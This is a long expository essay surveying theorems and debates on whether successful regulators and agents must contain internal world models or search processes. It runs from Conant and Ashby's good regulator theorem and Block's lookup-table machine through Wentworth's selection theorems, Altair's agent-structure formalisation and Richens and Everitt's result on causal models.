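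Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour by building or simulating it, have collected similar cases. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles whose light sensors connect directly to their wheels, so they turn towards a lamp or away from it. Randall Beer evolved simulated agents, controlled by small neural networks, that tell falling circles from diamonds by moving around underneath them.

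None of this contradicts the internal model principle. A robot that avoids chair legs doesn't have to hold any quantity at exactly zero against a disturbance that never stops, and a small steady error in its heading does no harm. Brooks's claim was also about organisation. He held that the parts of an intelligent system need not communicate through representations, which still allows an activity to store a number or two. His robots are, however, evidence against the popular reading of Conant and Ashby, that an engineer who wants good control must begin by building a model.

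Sepulchre and colleagues describe an experiment that hints at how a system can be reliable without an accurate internal generator. In 1995 Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same cortical neuron 25 times. When they applied a constant current, the neuron's spikes soon drifted out of step from one trial to the next. When they applied the same irregular current every time, the spikes came at nearly the same moments, because the incoming signal kept their timing consistent. Sepulchre and colleagues suggest that engineers could likewise regulate only certain events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through the vertical, and let the path in between vary. No theory of this kind of regulation exists yet.

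### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues accept that machines like these do their tasks without any apparent model. They prove that every good regulator nevertheless has a model, in the sense that an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as readings come in. The theorem depends on the meaning of "interpret", which they define precisely.

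Time proceeds in steps, and nothing is random. Each state x of the agent fixes an action r(x). The environment responds by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading s, and the reading moves the agent to a new state u(x, s). The observer chooses a *good set*, the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty *regulating set* of good pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

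The reflex thermostat is a good test because nobody designed it to contain a model. It is ON after a reading below 20 degrees and OFF otherwise. The room warms or cools by one degree per step, and success means staying between 19 and 21. From OFF at 20 degrees, the room cools to 19 and the thermostat switches ON. The room then warms to 20, the thermostat switches OFF, and the cycle repeats. The pairs (OFF, 20) and (ON, 19) therefore form a regulating set.

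The observer uses that set to attribute beliefs to the agent. In state x, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with x. This belief is written ψ(x), the set of all y such that (x, y) is in the regulating set. When the thermostat is in OFF, for example, the observer says it believes the room is at 20, and when it is in ON, that the room is at 19.

An arbitrary assignment of beliefs to states would not be acceptable. Suppose a person knew that the environment was in one of the states in ψ(x), knew how the environment works, took action r(x), and received the reading s. That person could work out which states the environment might now be in. The belief that the observer assigns to the agent's next state must include all of them:

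update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The thermostat satisfies the rule. In the ON state, the believed temperature is 19, and since the heater is on, the temperature must next be 20. A reading of 20 agrees with this and moves the thermostat to OFF, where the believed temperature is 20. The rule doesn't apply to readings that the belief rules out.

The new belief can be less precise than the evidence allows. The thermostat also has a larger regulating set, which adds the pairs (OFF, 21) and (ON, 20). With this set, the belief is "20 or 21" in OFF and "19 or 20" in ON. Starting from ON, a reading of 20 would be enough to narrow the belief to 20, but the thermostat moves to OFF, where the belief is still "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues count this as forgetting, which they permit.

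The observer also attributes a goal to each agent state: the environment states paired with it in the good set. An agent is a good regulator from its own point of view if its beliefs update consistently, it believes in every state that its goal is satisfied, and its belief in at least one state could be true in some environment state. The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator in the ordinary sense exactly when it is one in this subjective sense.

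The proof is mostly a translation between the two descriptions. A pair of agent state x and environment state y never leaves a regulating set once it is in it, so if the set allows y alongside x now, it also allows the next environment state alongside the next agent state. This is the rule for updating beliefs, written from the agent's side. The other conditions match in the same way. Virgo and colleagues describe the beliefs and goals as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

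### When the beliefs are trivial

Their example of a trivial model is a doorstop. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which amounts to "things are as they should be, and will stay that way". The belief may be complicated to write down, but it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective has beliefs about the culprit that change with every clue.

The controllers in the sunlit room fall between them, if they act in small steps. The fixed controller has one state, and the observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the sunlight is 1. The observer can attribute to the integral controller the belief that the sunlight equals z, which changes with z, as we would expect from the internal model principle. Baltieri and colleagues prove in general that every model in the principle's sense also gives a consistent set of beliefs. These beliefs are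 simple and don't depend on observations, since a controller on target receives zero error whatever the disturbance is.

For the proportional controller, whether the attributed belief is trivial depends on which regulating set the observer chooses. Suppose success means an error of at most 0.1, the sunlight can be anything between −1 and 1, and the controller's state is its last reading. With the largest regulating set, the attributed belief is that the sunlight is between −1 and 1, whatever the reading. But the settled states alone, where the error is a tenth of the sunlight, also form a regulating set, and with that set the attributed belief is that the sunlight is ten times the reading. For a device with a single state, the belief is trivial under any choice, because it can never vary.

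Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is supposed to achieve, and which regulating set explains its success. They hold that these choices aren't arbitrary, because the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. But the beliefs attributed to the agent still depend on the observer as much as on the agent.

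### Whether this answers Brooks

By the new theorem, an observer can attribute beliefs to any robot that regulates something successfully, so no successful robot, including any of Brooks's, could be a counterexample. Brooks asked whether an engineer needs to put representations into a robot, and whether its parts need to exchange them. The theorem holds equally for robots with and without a central map, so it neither supports nor undermines his engineering claim. Virgo and colleagues agree with him that an engineer need not begin by building a model.

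The theorem is so general partly because it requires very little of a regulator. The regulating set only has to be non-empty, so it can be tiny. A pencil balanced perfectly on its point satisfies the definition because it stays upright forever if nothing touches it, even though the slightest push would make it fall. The internal model principle, by contrast, requires the error to vanish from every starting point and for a range of parameters, and this extra requirement forces a particular structure on the controller.

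The observer must also know a great deal in advance. We needed the rule by which the room warms and cools to write down the thermostat's beliefs, and the model we then attributed to the thermostat was that same rule. Virgo and colleagues suggest that their theory might help to ground work like that of Richens and colleagues, but their own theorem, unlike Richens and colleagues' theorem about goals, gives an observer no new information about the environment.

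A useful question remains about how much an agent's beliefs have to vary for a given task. An agent that has to find out which of two buttons raises a number needs different beliefs after different discoveries, whereas the doorstop needs only one belief. Virgo and colleagues say that an agent's beliefs are non-trivial when it is "intertwined" with its environment, and they expect much more can be proved about this. They suggest scoring the observer's possible choices numerically, or studying all of them at once, but they don't yet offer a measure.

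## The agent-structure problem as stated from 2019

We can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop, so we learn little about a device's mechanism from being able to describe it as having beliefs. In 2019, researchers on agency began to ask directly what a system that behaves like an agent must contain. The lookup table was the obvious difficulty, as it had been for philosophers of mind decades earlier.

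### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. He was arguing against a refined version of the Turing test. In the ordinary test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Under the refined version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

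Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible throughout, and stores the list in a machine. A judge types a remark. The machine randomly chooses a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine chooses a conversation that matches all three lines so far and prints its fourth line.

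Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The reasoning doesn't apply to every machine, because one with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out its own replies. The reasoning also applies beyond conversation, because sense organs can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so in principle programmers could store a robot's response to every sequence of them.

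No one could build the lookup table because it would need too many entries. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott 2013) limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters. Even so, an alphabet of 100 characters allows more than 10^1000 opening messages.

McDermott also disputes Block's verdict. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and software then converts it automatically into a table, trading computation for storage. Nobody has to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, counts against its intelligence. But neither denies that a system can, in principle, reply sensibly for an hour without working anything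 out during that hour.

According to McDermott, John McCarthy mentioned the table in passing in 1956, and Dowe and Hajek proposed a remedy in the late 1990s. They would require any program taking the test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail credits his short post with raising the question within agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are. Garrabrant thought the question was not well specified, and suggested asking instead whether anyone could define its terms so that the implication was true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, for example, would make the implication trivially true. He mostly expected the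 answer to be no, but hoped the attempt would clarify the terms.

He suggested that the architecture could be defined as a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

Garrabrant did not accept the lookup table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent is to have an agent-like system search for it. A simple program could print every possible table, including such a table, but someone would still have to pick it out. He therefore proposed a longer version of the conjecture, under which any program that behaves like an agent has agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

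Block's machine fits this longer version of the conjecture because of its programmers, and McDermott's fits because software made it from a model of a mind. But the longer version is less useful for predicting what a system will do. If someone copied the thermostat table from a planner, but only for histories that a working heater can produce, the planner in the table's history would be no help once the electrician had rewired the heater. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. Training is a search for parameters that score well, so every trained network has a search in its causal history, however it works inside.

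A commenter raised the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. One could say that the wasp is not an agent, or that it is part of a larger agent, evolution, which did the searching among the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. He also suspected that evolution alone couldn't get far beyond *Sphex*-like behaviour without producing an organism that does some optimising itself. The commenter pointed out that the conjecture is almost guaranteed to be true if the definitions are so broad that anything carrying information about the world is a world model and any process that yields information about outcomes is a search.

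### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth approached the problem by asking which systems survive a selection process, such as natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system or economic competition. He wanted to know what kind of thing a goal or a world model is, and how such parts connect to each other and to the world. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who discards some designs and keeps others, and a market in which unsuccessful traders go bankrupt.

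Some older results already have roughly this form. One concludes that an agent with internal state may have several measures of value instead of one. For example, a couple might be choosing how to heat their home, where one cares about warmth and the other about money. They can have 20 degrees for £5, 18 degrees for £3 or 18 degrees for £4. They shouldn't choose 18 degrees for £4, because the same warmth is available for less. Either of the other options is defensible, since neither is both warmer and cheaper. By the theorem, any strategy that ends up with the equivalent of the £4 option is worse than some other available strategy.

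As Wentworth notes, this is not strictly a result about selection. We expect the better strategy to win if all else is equal, but a wasteful strategy can survive if no competitor has found the better one or if the better one takes more resources to run. The theorem also doesn't show whether the couple plan ahead or have a model of their heating. Wentworth lists some existing selection theorems, including his own repair of the good regulator theorem, which does concern models.

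### What Wentworth asked for in 2022

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem that Wentworth hoped to prove. The theorem would show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or the strength of the optimisation increases. Wentworth (2022) then explained what would count as a solution, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*.

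"Far away" means that the system's influence must pass through layers of intermediate variables, as when someone keeps a cottage abroad at 20 degrees by writing to a caretaker. The reference to size is there mainly to allow arguments from compression, in which a system must generate its answers because it has too little room to store them.

Wentworth's notion of search is stricter than generating candidate actions and comparing them. He defines a search process as a component that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Apart from random disturbances, it interacts with the rest of the system only through that goal and plan. The planning thermostat compares "on" with "off" for any target temperature, but it can't handle other kinds of goal, so it is at best a very limited case of search in this sense. The world model must also be a separate component. It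 takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, and the goal will probably refer to things that the model represents. Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like.

Under these rules, a proof that a system behaves as if it had a model does not qualify. Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem as an example of such a proof. He also rules out frameworks in which the environment has no hidden state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would fail both requirements, because it recovers the model from the agent's choices and assumes that the agent sees the full state.

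Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work in all such frameworks. He expected people to attempt a disproof by modelling systems as arbitrary programs and citing Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He replies that real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs. One could "prove" that learning is impossible in the same way, by letting the function to be learned be arbitrary.

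This asymmetry is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Wentworth said that if someone produced a counterexample, he wouldn't be surprised to find that his description of the problem had left something out.

Thane Ruthenis pointed out in the comments that the steering should be robust, and Wentworth, who had always meant this, added the word. Ruthenis imagined a thermostat that holds its room at a set temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. The thermostat would have to predict interference and counteract it in advance. It would also face attacks it had never seen, so it would need a general way to derive new solutions from what it knew. This is probably the best intuitive case for the conjecture. But Ruthenis counts any internal process that allows a system to predict and counteract as a world model, so the first half of his argument, about prediction, is true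 by definition and doesn't show that the system has a separate world-model component.

### Bombs, viruses and natural selection

Alex Flint, another commenter, suggested several systems that control distant things without a model or a plan, including a nuclear bomb, which does so very reliably. Eigil Rischel answered that a bomb scatters objects into a large range of states, the opposite of what the premise requires. Adam Jermyn added that a bomb succeeds by brute force and does the same thing wherever it explodes, so the theorem might need to require actions that depend on the starting situation.

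Flint also mentioned a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer running a script that takes over other machines through an unknown security flaw. Jermyn denied that either was robust, because people develop immunity and vaccines, and engineers fix the flaw. Rischel argued that a computer is very unlikely to contain such a script unless somebody put it there, and that person has a world model. Flint replied that by this reasoning the person is an even less likely arrangement of atoms than the computer with its script.

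Natural selection was the hardest case. A species that spreads and alters each place it colonises controls remote parts of the world, slowly but robustly. DNA is adapted to the world, so it resembles a world model, and natural selection resembles very short-sighted planning, but both descriptions need so many caveats that Jermyn wondered whether world models and planning were the right concepts.

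Flint made the case more concrete with a computer that builds simple robots. Every day it makes more robots like those that collected the most of some resource the day before. The computer and its robots improve, but we can't point to a component that is the model or the planner. To speed up progress, engineers could train a predictor on video from the robots to estimate how well any robot policy would do, and have the computer search for policies with high predicted scores. The new system has a clear world model and a clear search process, while the original had neither in any obvious form. Flint suspected that combining a model with search is a very clean way to organise information for action, but only one of several.

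### A planner without a separate model

Flint also described an agent that uses models but never stores an overall one. Suppose a controller has to warm a room by one degree but doesn't know whether a unit of fuel warms it by one degree or two. Past readings favour one degree by three to one.

An ordinary planner would calculate probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and then choose the amount of fuel with the smallest expected squared error, which is 0.71 units. Flint's agent starts with any amount and repeats a short routine. It generates both hypotheses, scores each against the readings, and adjusts the planned amount slightly to reduce the error that each hypothesis predicts, giving the one-degree hypothesis three times as much weight. It then discards the hypotheses. With small enough adjustments, the plan also settles at 0.71, although the agent never stores its overall belief about the heater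 in memory.

Another commenter asked whether the agent is still modelling when it scores the hypotheses. It is, in the sense that one step of its routine assesses hypotheses against evidence. But Wentworth wants a component that represents the world and answers queries about it, and Flint's agent doesn't have one. Flint thought it would be very interesting if someone could show that the most efficient version of such an agent must separate modelling from planning. The conjecture would then depend on limited resources as well as on success.

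### Altair's formalisation

In early 2024, at the part-time research programme AI Safety Camp, Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to state the problem mathematically. The camp was too short for them to find or prove a theorem, so *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the form one might take.

Altair runs each policy for *t* steps in every environment in a class. The policy sees only observations, not the full state, and the environments may differ in how they respond to actions and in what they reveal. A performance measure turns the collection of these histories into a single number. Altair leaves the measure open, but he says the natural choice is an average of how good the resulting states are, with more weight on environments that have short descriptions.

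The next step is to discard every policy that falls short of the ideal score by more than some amount δ, or whose description is longer than *n*. Altair hopes for a theorem about the degree of agent structure of the policies that remain:

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here struct(π) is the degree of agent structure of policy π, from 0 to 1, and ε is a margin that depends on the length of the run, the shortfall and the size limit. If ε were 0.2 for some test, every policy that passed it would have a degree of at least 0.8. An engineer who knew only a machine-learning system's size, run length and score could calculate its minimum degree of agent structure. The statement is trivially true if ε is always 1, so a theorem would have to show that ε shrinks towards 0 as runs get longer and the shortfall gets smaller.

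If the size limit *n* is too small, no policy performs well, so Altair keeps *n* at least as large as the length of a real agent's description. The limit therefore can never exclude a successful program that is shorter than the agent, whatever the program's structure.

Altair thinks some version of the idea is probably true, but he allows that a whole family of policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure. He would find a proof of that equally exciting. He also suggests weaker targets, such as showing that any policy that does better than average has at least some agent structure. The team identified which objects still need definitions.

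### Why tables run out of room

The best-understood part of the programme is the argument that a size limit excludes lookup tables. Take an agent that receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps and then chooses between two actions. By the last step there are 10^20 possible sequences of observations, and the table needs a row for each. The agent's own past actions don't need to appear in the rows, because the observations already determine them, a saving that McDermott points out for Block's machine. If the rows are in a fixed order, each can consist of a single bit for "on" or "off":

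| Steps | Rows for the last step | Storage at one bit per row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 bytes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 12.5 kilobytes |
| 10 | 10^10 | 1.25 gigabytes |
| 20 | 10^20 | 12.5 million terabytes |

The earlier steps add about a ninth as much again.

A planning program for the same task can be tiny. Suppose the 10 observations are the 10 states of the environment, and the transition probabilities never change. The planner stores a probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 numbers, or 800 bytes at four bytes each. It also needs a few kilobytes of code to find the best action at each step, working backwards from the last. Planning for 40 steps requires changing only one number in the code, while the table would need 10^40 rows for the last step. For three steps, the table is smaller than the planner, so the argument works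 only when the test is long or varied enough.

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) gives an exact version for a black box that maps strings to strings. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input and its output, however compressed. If the table has *M* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, the most efficient code uses log₂(*M*/*m*) bits for an entry that occurs *m* times. A table whose entries are all different therefore needs at least *M* log₂ *M* bits.

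Suppose the box contains a program of 10,000 bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Once it has answered correctly on 502 different inputs, a table that reproduced those answers would need 1,004 entries and at least 10,011 bits, so the program can't be a table. It might still be computing a different function that agrees on those 502 inputs. Harwood calls the result a "(very weak!)" selection theorem, because it uses a program's length and behaviour to infer something else about its structure.

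### Short programs that are neither tables nor planners

Ruling out tables still leaves some agents that don't plan. In the 20-step task, the agent sees the state and the transition probabilities are fixed, so the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. A rule with 10 × 20 = 200 one-bit entries is therefore enough to act optimally. It takes 25 bytes, compared with 800 for the planner's probabilities, and it doesn't predict outcomes or compare options. Whoever wrote the rule may have used a planner to fill in the entries, which would satisfy Garrabrant's longer conjecture but not Wentworth's.

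Varied environments are meant to deal with such rules, because a fixed set of 200 actions will do badly in most environments if their transition probabilities differ. But an agent that repeats the 20-step task many times in one environment can keep a running average of how well each action has turned out in each state at each step, which takes 400 numbers, and mostly choose the action with the higher average. With enough exploration, its performance approaches the best possible, although it never estimates a transition probability. Altair expects agents to pull ahead of simpler methods as runs get longer, but here a planner that learns the probabilities would usually do better early on, and the averaging program would eventually catch up.

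Many programs also combine computation with lookup. Harwood's example is a program that finds the last digit of a whole number by arithmetic and then looks up that digit's square in a table of ten entries. He counts this as computing the function, since the program has captured something real about it. A commenter pointed out that a program could also use arithmetic on the input to find the right row, without storing the input. Harwood agreed that ruling out any use of a table depends on the number of different outputs. An agent with two actions has only two outputs, so this stricter test excludes almost nothing.

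If the agent's goal changes from run to run, the 200-entry rule needs another 200 entries for every new goal, while the planner can reuse its model and needs only the new goal. But nobody has proved that the shortest program that succeeds across many goals must be a planner, and researchers who want to know whether a trained network plans have had to look inside it.

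## The 2021 repair of the good regulator theorem

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which repairs Conant and Ashby's result, Wentworth had already used a limit on memory to infer what a system stores. A regulator that must prepare for many possible tasks, and that keeps as little information as it can, stores the equivalent of a probability for each state of the system it controls. According to Harwood, people have called this the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

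Wentworth repaired the theorem in three steps. He replaced low entropy with expected utility as the objective, limited the regulator to evidence about the system, and required it to store a summary of that evidence before learning its task. Only the last step leads to a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure.

### Utility instead of entropy

Under Conant and Ashby's criterion, a house that is certainly cold is better than one that is warm nine days in ten. Wentworth instead gives each outcome a number, its utility, and requires the regulator to maximise *expected utility*, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If a warm house is worth 1 and a cold one 0, switching on the heater has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it off has 0.

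Using expected utility also simplifies the mathematics. Expected utility is a weighted sum over the possible observations, so the regulator can find the best response to each observation separately, which it can't do with entropy.

### Evidence instead of the state

Wentworth's regulator receives an observation X, which may reveal only part of the system's state S. The *posterior*, P(S | X), is the probability distribution over possible states given the observation. The simplest optimal regulator responds the same way to any two observations that give the same posterior, so its action is a function of the posterior.

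Wentworth calls this notion of a model only "a little less silly" than the original. It still constrains only the regulator's behaviour.

Harwood's generalisation of January 2025 belongs to this step. It proves the same result for entropy when the regulator doesn't know the full state. But it still requires exactly minimal entropy, and its regulator still observes once and acts once, so it doesn't extend the theorem about stored summaries.

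Minimising entropy does strengthen one part of the result. Suppose again that the regulator learns only whether the dial starts at 0, and leaves the dial alone when it doesn't. Always moving the dial from 0 to 1 gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, as does always moving it from 0 to 2. Choosing between the two moves by coin toss gives 1 bit. An entropy-minimising regulator must therefore always make the same move, whereas a regulator that maximises expected utility loses nothing by randomising between equally good actions.

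### A summary stored before the task arrives

In the final version, the regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives a second message, Y, which specifies the task, and chooses its action R using only M and Y. The outcome depends on the action, the state and the task. Wentworth describes Y as determining which game the regulator will play.

The theorem has four conditions:

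- The regulator's actions maximise expected utility.
- The evidence arrives before the task, so the regulator has to remember whatever it will need.
- The summary contains as little information as possible without making any action worse.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one task for which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions, two observations lead to the same summary exactly when they lead to the same posterior:

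M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The summary is isomorphic to the posterior. Each possible posterior has its own summary, but the summary can take any form, just as a number can be written in any notation.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose the regulator watches someone toss a coin ten times. It doesn't know the coin's bias (the chance of heads), and before the tosses every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It writes a note and then loses the record of the tosses. Then it learns the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and decides whether to buy it. Here X is the record, S is the bias, M is the note, Y is the price and R is the decision.

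The order of the tosses is no evidence about the bias, so the 1,024 possible records lead to only 11 posteriors, one for each possible number of heads. If the record has *h* heads, the chance that the next toss lands heads is (*h* + 1)/12. With three heads, for example, the ticket is worth 33p on average.

Suppose the price will be 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70, 80 or 90 pence. After no heads, the ticket is worth about 8p, so the regulator should refuse every price. Each additional head makes one more price worth paying. The regulator should accept 10p after one head, 10p or 20p after two, and all ten prices after ten. It should therefore accept a different set of prices for each of the 11 possible head counts. If it wrote the same note for two head counts, it would make a mistake at some price, so it needs 11 different notes, and more would not help.

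With fewer possible prices, it needs fewer notes:

| Possible prices | Different notes needed | Average information in the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55p only | 2 | 0.99 bits |
| 30p or 70p | 3 | 1.54 bits |
| All ten | 11 | 3.46 bits |

The full record of the tosses contains 8.45 bits on average. If the price is always 55p, one bit is enough, because the regulator's best choice depends only on whether there were at least six heads.

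The number of tasks matters less than whether they call for different actions. If the price could be any whole number of pence from 92 to 99, there would be eight tasks. But the ticket is never worth more than 91.7p, so the regulator would always refuse and its note could be blank. With the dial that has a reset button, pressing the button is best whatever the regulator believes, so it doesn't need to remember anything either.

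### Why the summary must match the posterior

The proof compares *strategies*, where a strategy specifies what the regulator will do in each possible task.

Two different records can give the same posterior, such as seven heads followed by three tails, and three tails followed by seven heads. The regulator then faces the same problem at every price, so the same strategy is best for both records. If it wrote different notes for them, it would store a distinction that never helps, which the minimal-information condition rules out.

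If two records lead to different posteriors, then by the condition on variety there is some price at which the best decisions differ. The regulator no longer has the record when it decides, so its decision depends only on its note and the price. If the notes were the same, it would make the same decision in both cases and be wrong in at least one, so the notes must differ.

To keep the proof simple, Wentworth assumes that each posterior has only one optimal strategy. He says the conclusion survives without this assumption. When there are ties, though, "different best actions" in the variety condition must mean that no single action is best for both posteriors. For example, if the possible prices were 10p, 20p and so on up to 90p, a regulator that had seen five heads would value the ticket at exactly 50p and would do equally well whether or not it bought at that price. It could use the same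 note for five heads as for four, so ten notes would be enough.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* objects that the result is an obvious corollary of the Minimal Map Theorem, which Wentworth himself uses. According to that theorem, the posterior is the smallest summary of some evidence that keeps everything relevant to a question. The post adds that a regulator needs to model only the utility of its options, not the environment. This is right when there is a single price, because the note need only record whether to buy. But a note listing the expected profit at each of the ten prices would also have 11 versions, and anyone could work out the head count from it. When the tasks are varied enough, modelling the utilities requires as much information as modelling the system. A commenter, presumably Wentworth because he calls the repaired theorem "my own version", endorses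 the post's view of the 1970 theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses its view of the repair.

### What kind of model the summary is

The regulator's decisions depend on the note. If someone changes it from "3" to "8", the decisions change at every price from 40p to 70p, as they should for a coin that has landed heads eight times. An observer can also infer, without reading the note, that the regulator's memory distinguishes at least 11 cases. The observer shows the regulator different records, offers it all ten prices each time, and finds 11 strategies. The inference requires knowing that the regulator can't look at the record again.

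In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth concludes that the system's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model". "Explicit" is too strong, because the regulator in the example can store the number 7 without representing any probabilities. It could also look up its note in a table of 1,024 records and its decision in another table of 110 entries, one for each combination of note and price. The theorem determines which cases the memory must distinguish, but not how the regulator fills or uses the memory.

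Whether the summary predicts how the environment responds to actions depends on what S represents. In the task with two buttons that raise and lower a number, S could be which button raises it. A regulator that had tried one button would need to store one bit, which would predict the effect of every later press. If S is only the present temperature of a room, the summary contains no information about how fast the heater warms the room. That knowledge is built into the rule the regulator uses to choose its action, and the theorem doesn't specify the rule's form.

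### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the requirement of exact optimality. If the ten prices are equally likely, the regulator with 11 notes makes an average profit of 14.7p per bet. A regulator with only four notes, for 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10 heads, can make 14.5p, which is less than 2% lower, even though it can't tell a coin that never landed heads from one that did so twice. An optimal regulator must remember whatever distinction a price requires, even if that price comes up only once in a million bets. Nayebi replaces exact optimality with low average regret, and so reaches weaker conclusions about memory that apply to imperfect agents.

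If we drop the requirement of minimal information, half of the proof still works. The notes must still differ whenever the posteriors differ, so the memory contains at least the posterior, but it may contain much more. A regulator could copy down all ten tosses and wait for the price before calculating anything. It would act optimally without summarising its evidence, so an engineer could not conclude from good performance that the system had a compact model.

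The theorem also needs a clear point at which evidence ends and tasks begin. In Wentworth's formulas, Y is independent of the state, so the price carries no evidence about the coin. If the regulator learned the coin's true bias together with the price, it could store nothing without doing worse. Brooks's robots come close to this case, because they can look at the world again when they need information. A thermostat gets new readings all the time, and its own actions affect them. We could cut its history at any moment and treat everything before the cut as X, but the later readings would also be evidence about the room. The theorem doesn't cover evidence that arrives after the cut, or actions that the regulator takes to gather evidence.

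The theorem makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. A reader commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* took it as a fairly rigorous argument for that conclusion. The natural way to apply the theorem to a network is to treat the training data as X, the parameters as M and a later input as Y. The three assumptions usually don't hold in that case, because training doesn't produce exactly optimal behaviour or reduce the information in the parameters to a minimum, and later inputs usually carry evidence about the world.

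### Wentworth's reservations

Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem assumes part of the structure it seems to prove. In *some existing selection theorems* he says that the agent's subsystems are "assumed to follow the causal structure in the diagram", and that the theorem then justifies calling one of them the model. The theorem doesn't show that a system without a separate memory stage would develop one.

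Wentworth gives further reservations in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), where he compares his theorem with an informal argument from *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a work on AI systems that do some optimising of their own. A selection process such as training can fix a system's choices in advance, but those choices then have to suit every environment the system might meet. A system that chooses while running can use what it has observed about its particular environment. If the best choice varies in a way that such observations predict, it makes sense to wait for them. The regulator similarly waits for the price before deciding. But he says his theorem captures only part of the argument, because it relies on a "somewhat-artificial information bottleneck" and has no selection process.

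Wentworth also doubts that optimality is the right starting point. He expects the most important selection theorems to be about optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters don't reduce its performance much. Natural selection can't reach even an excellent design if all the designs close to it do badly. Being best may also not be enough to survive selection. In the coin example, luck would affect the results of a few hundred bets far more than the difference between 11 notes and four. An optimum is robust if the system still performs well after a small but permanent change in its environment. He expects selection to favour robust optima because selection works from limited samples of the environment, which vary by chance.

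## The 2024 theorem on adapting to changed environments

Wentworth expected selection to favour systems that still perform well after a lasting change in their environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent adapts well to a wide enough range of such changes, an outsider can work out from its choices which variables in the environment influence which, and how strongly. Unlike Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, the proof needs no assumptions about the agent's memory or internal parts. But it does assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, and that its decisions have no effect on the environment.

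### Infection and fever

Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients, and the proportions in them are exactly right for the whole population:

| | No fever | Fever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not infected | 40 | 10 |
| Infected | 15 | 35 |

Suppose a set of medical records lists whether each patient is infected (X = 1 if so) and whether they have a fever (Y = 1 if so). Fever affects 20% of uninfected patients, 70% of infected patients and 45% of everyone. We can't tell from the records whether infection causes fever or fever makes people vulnerable to infection, because either could produce exactly these figures. Curing every infection would reduce the share of patients with a fever to 20% if infection causes fever, but would leave it at 45% if fever leads to infection.

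A causal model contains the missing information. Richens and Everitt use causal Bayesian networks, which consist of a graph and a set of probability tables. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes. If infection causes fever, the probability of any combination of the two is

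P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

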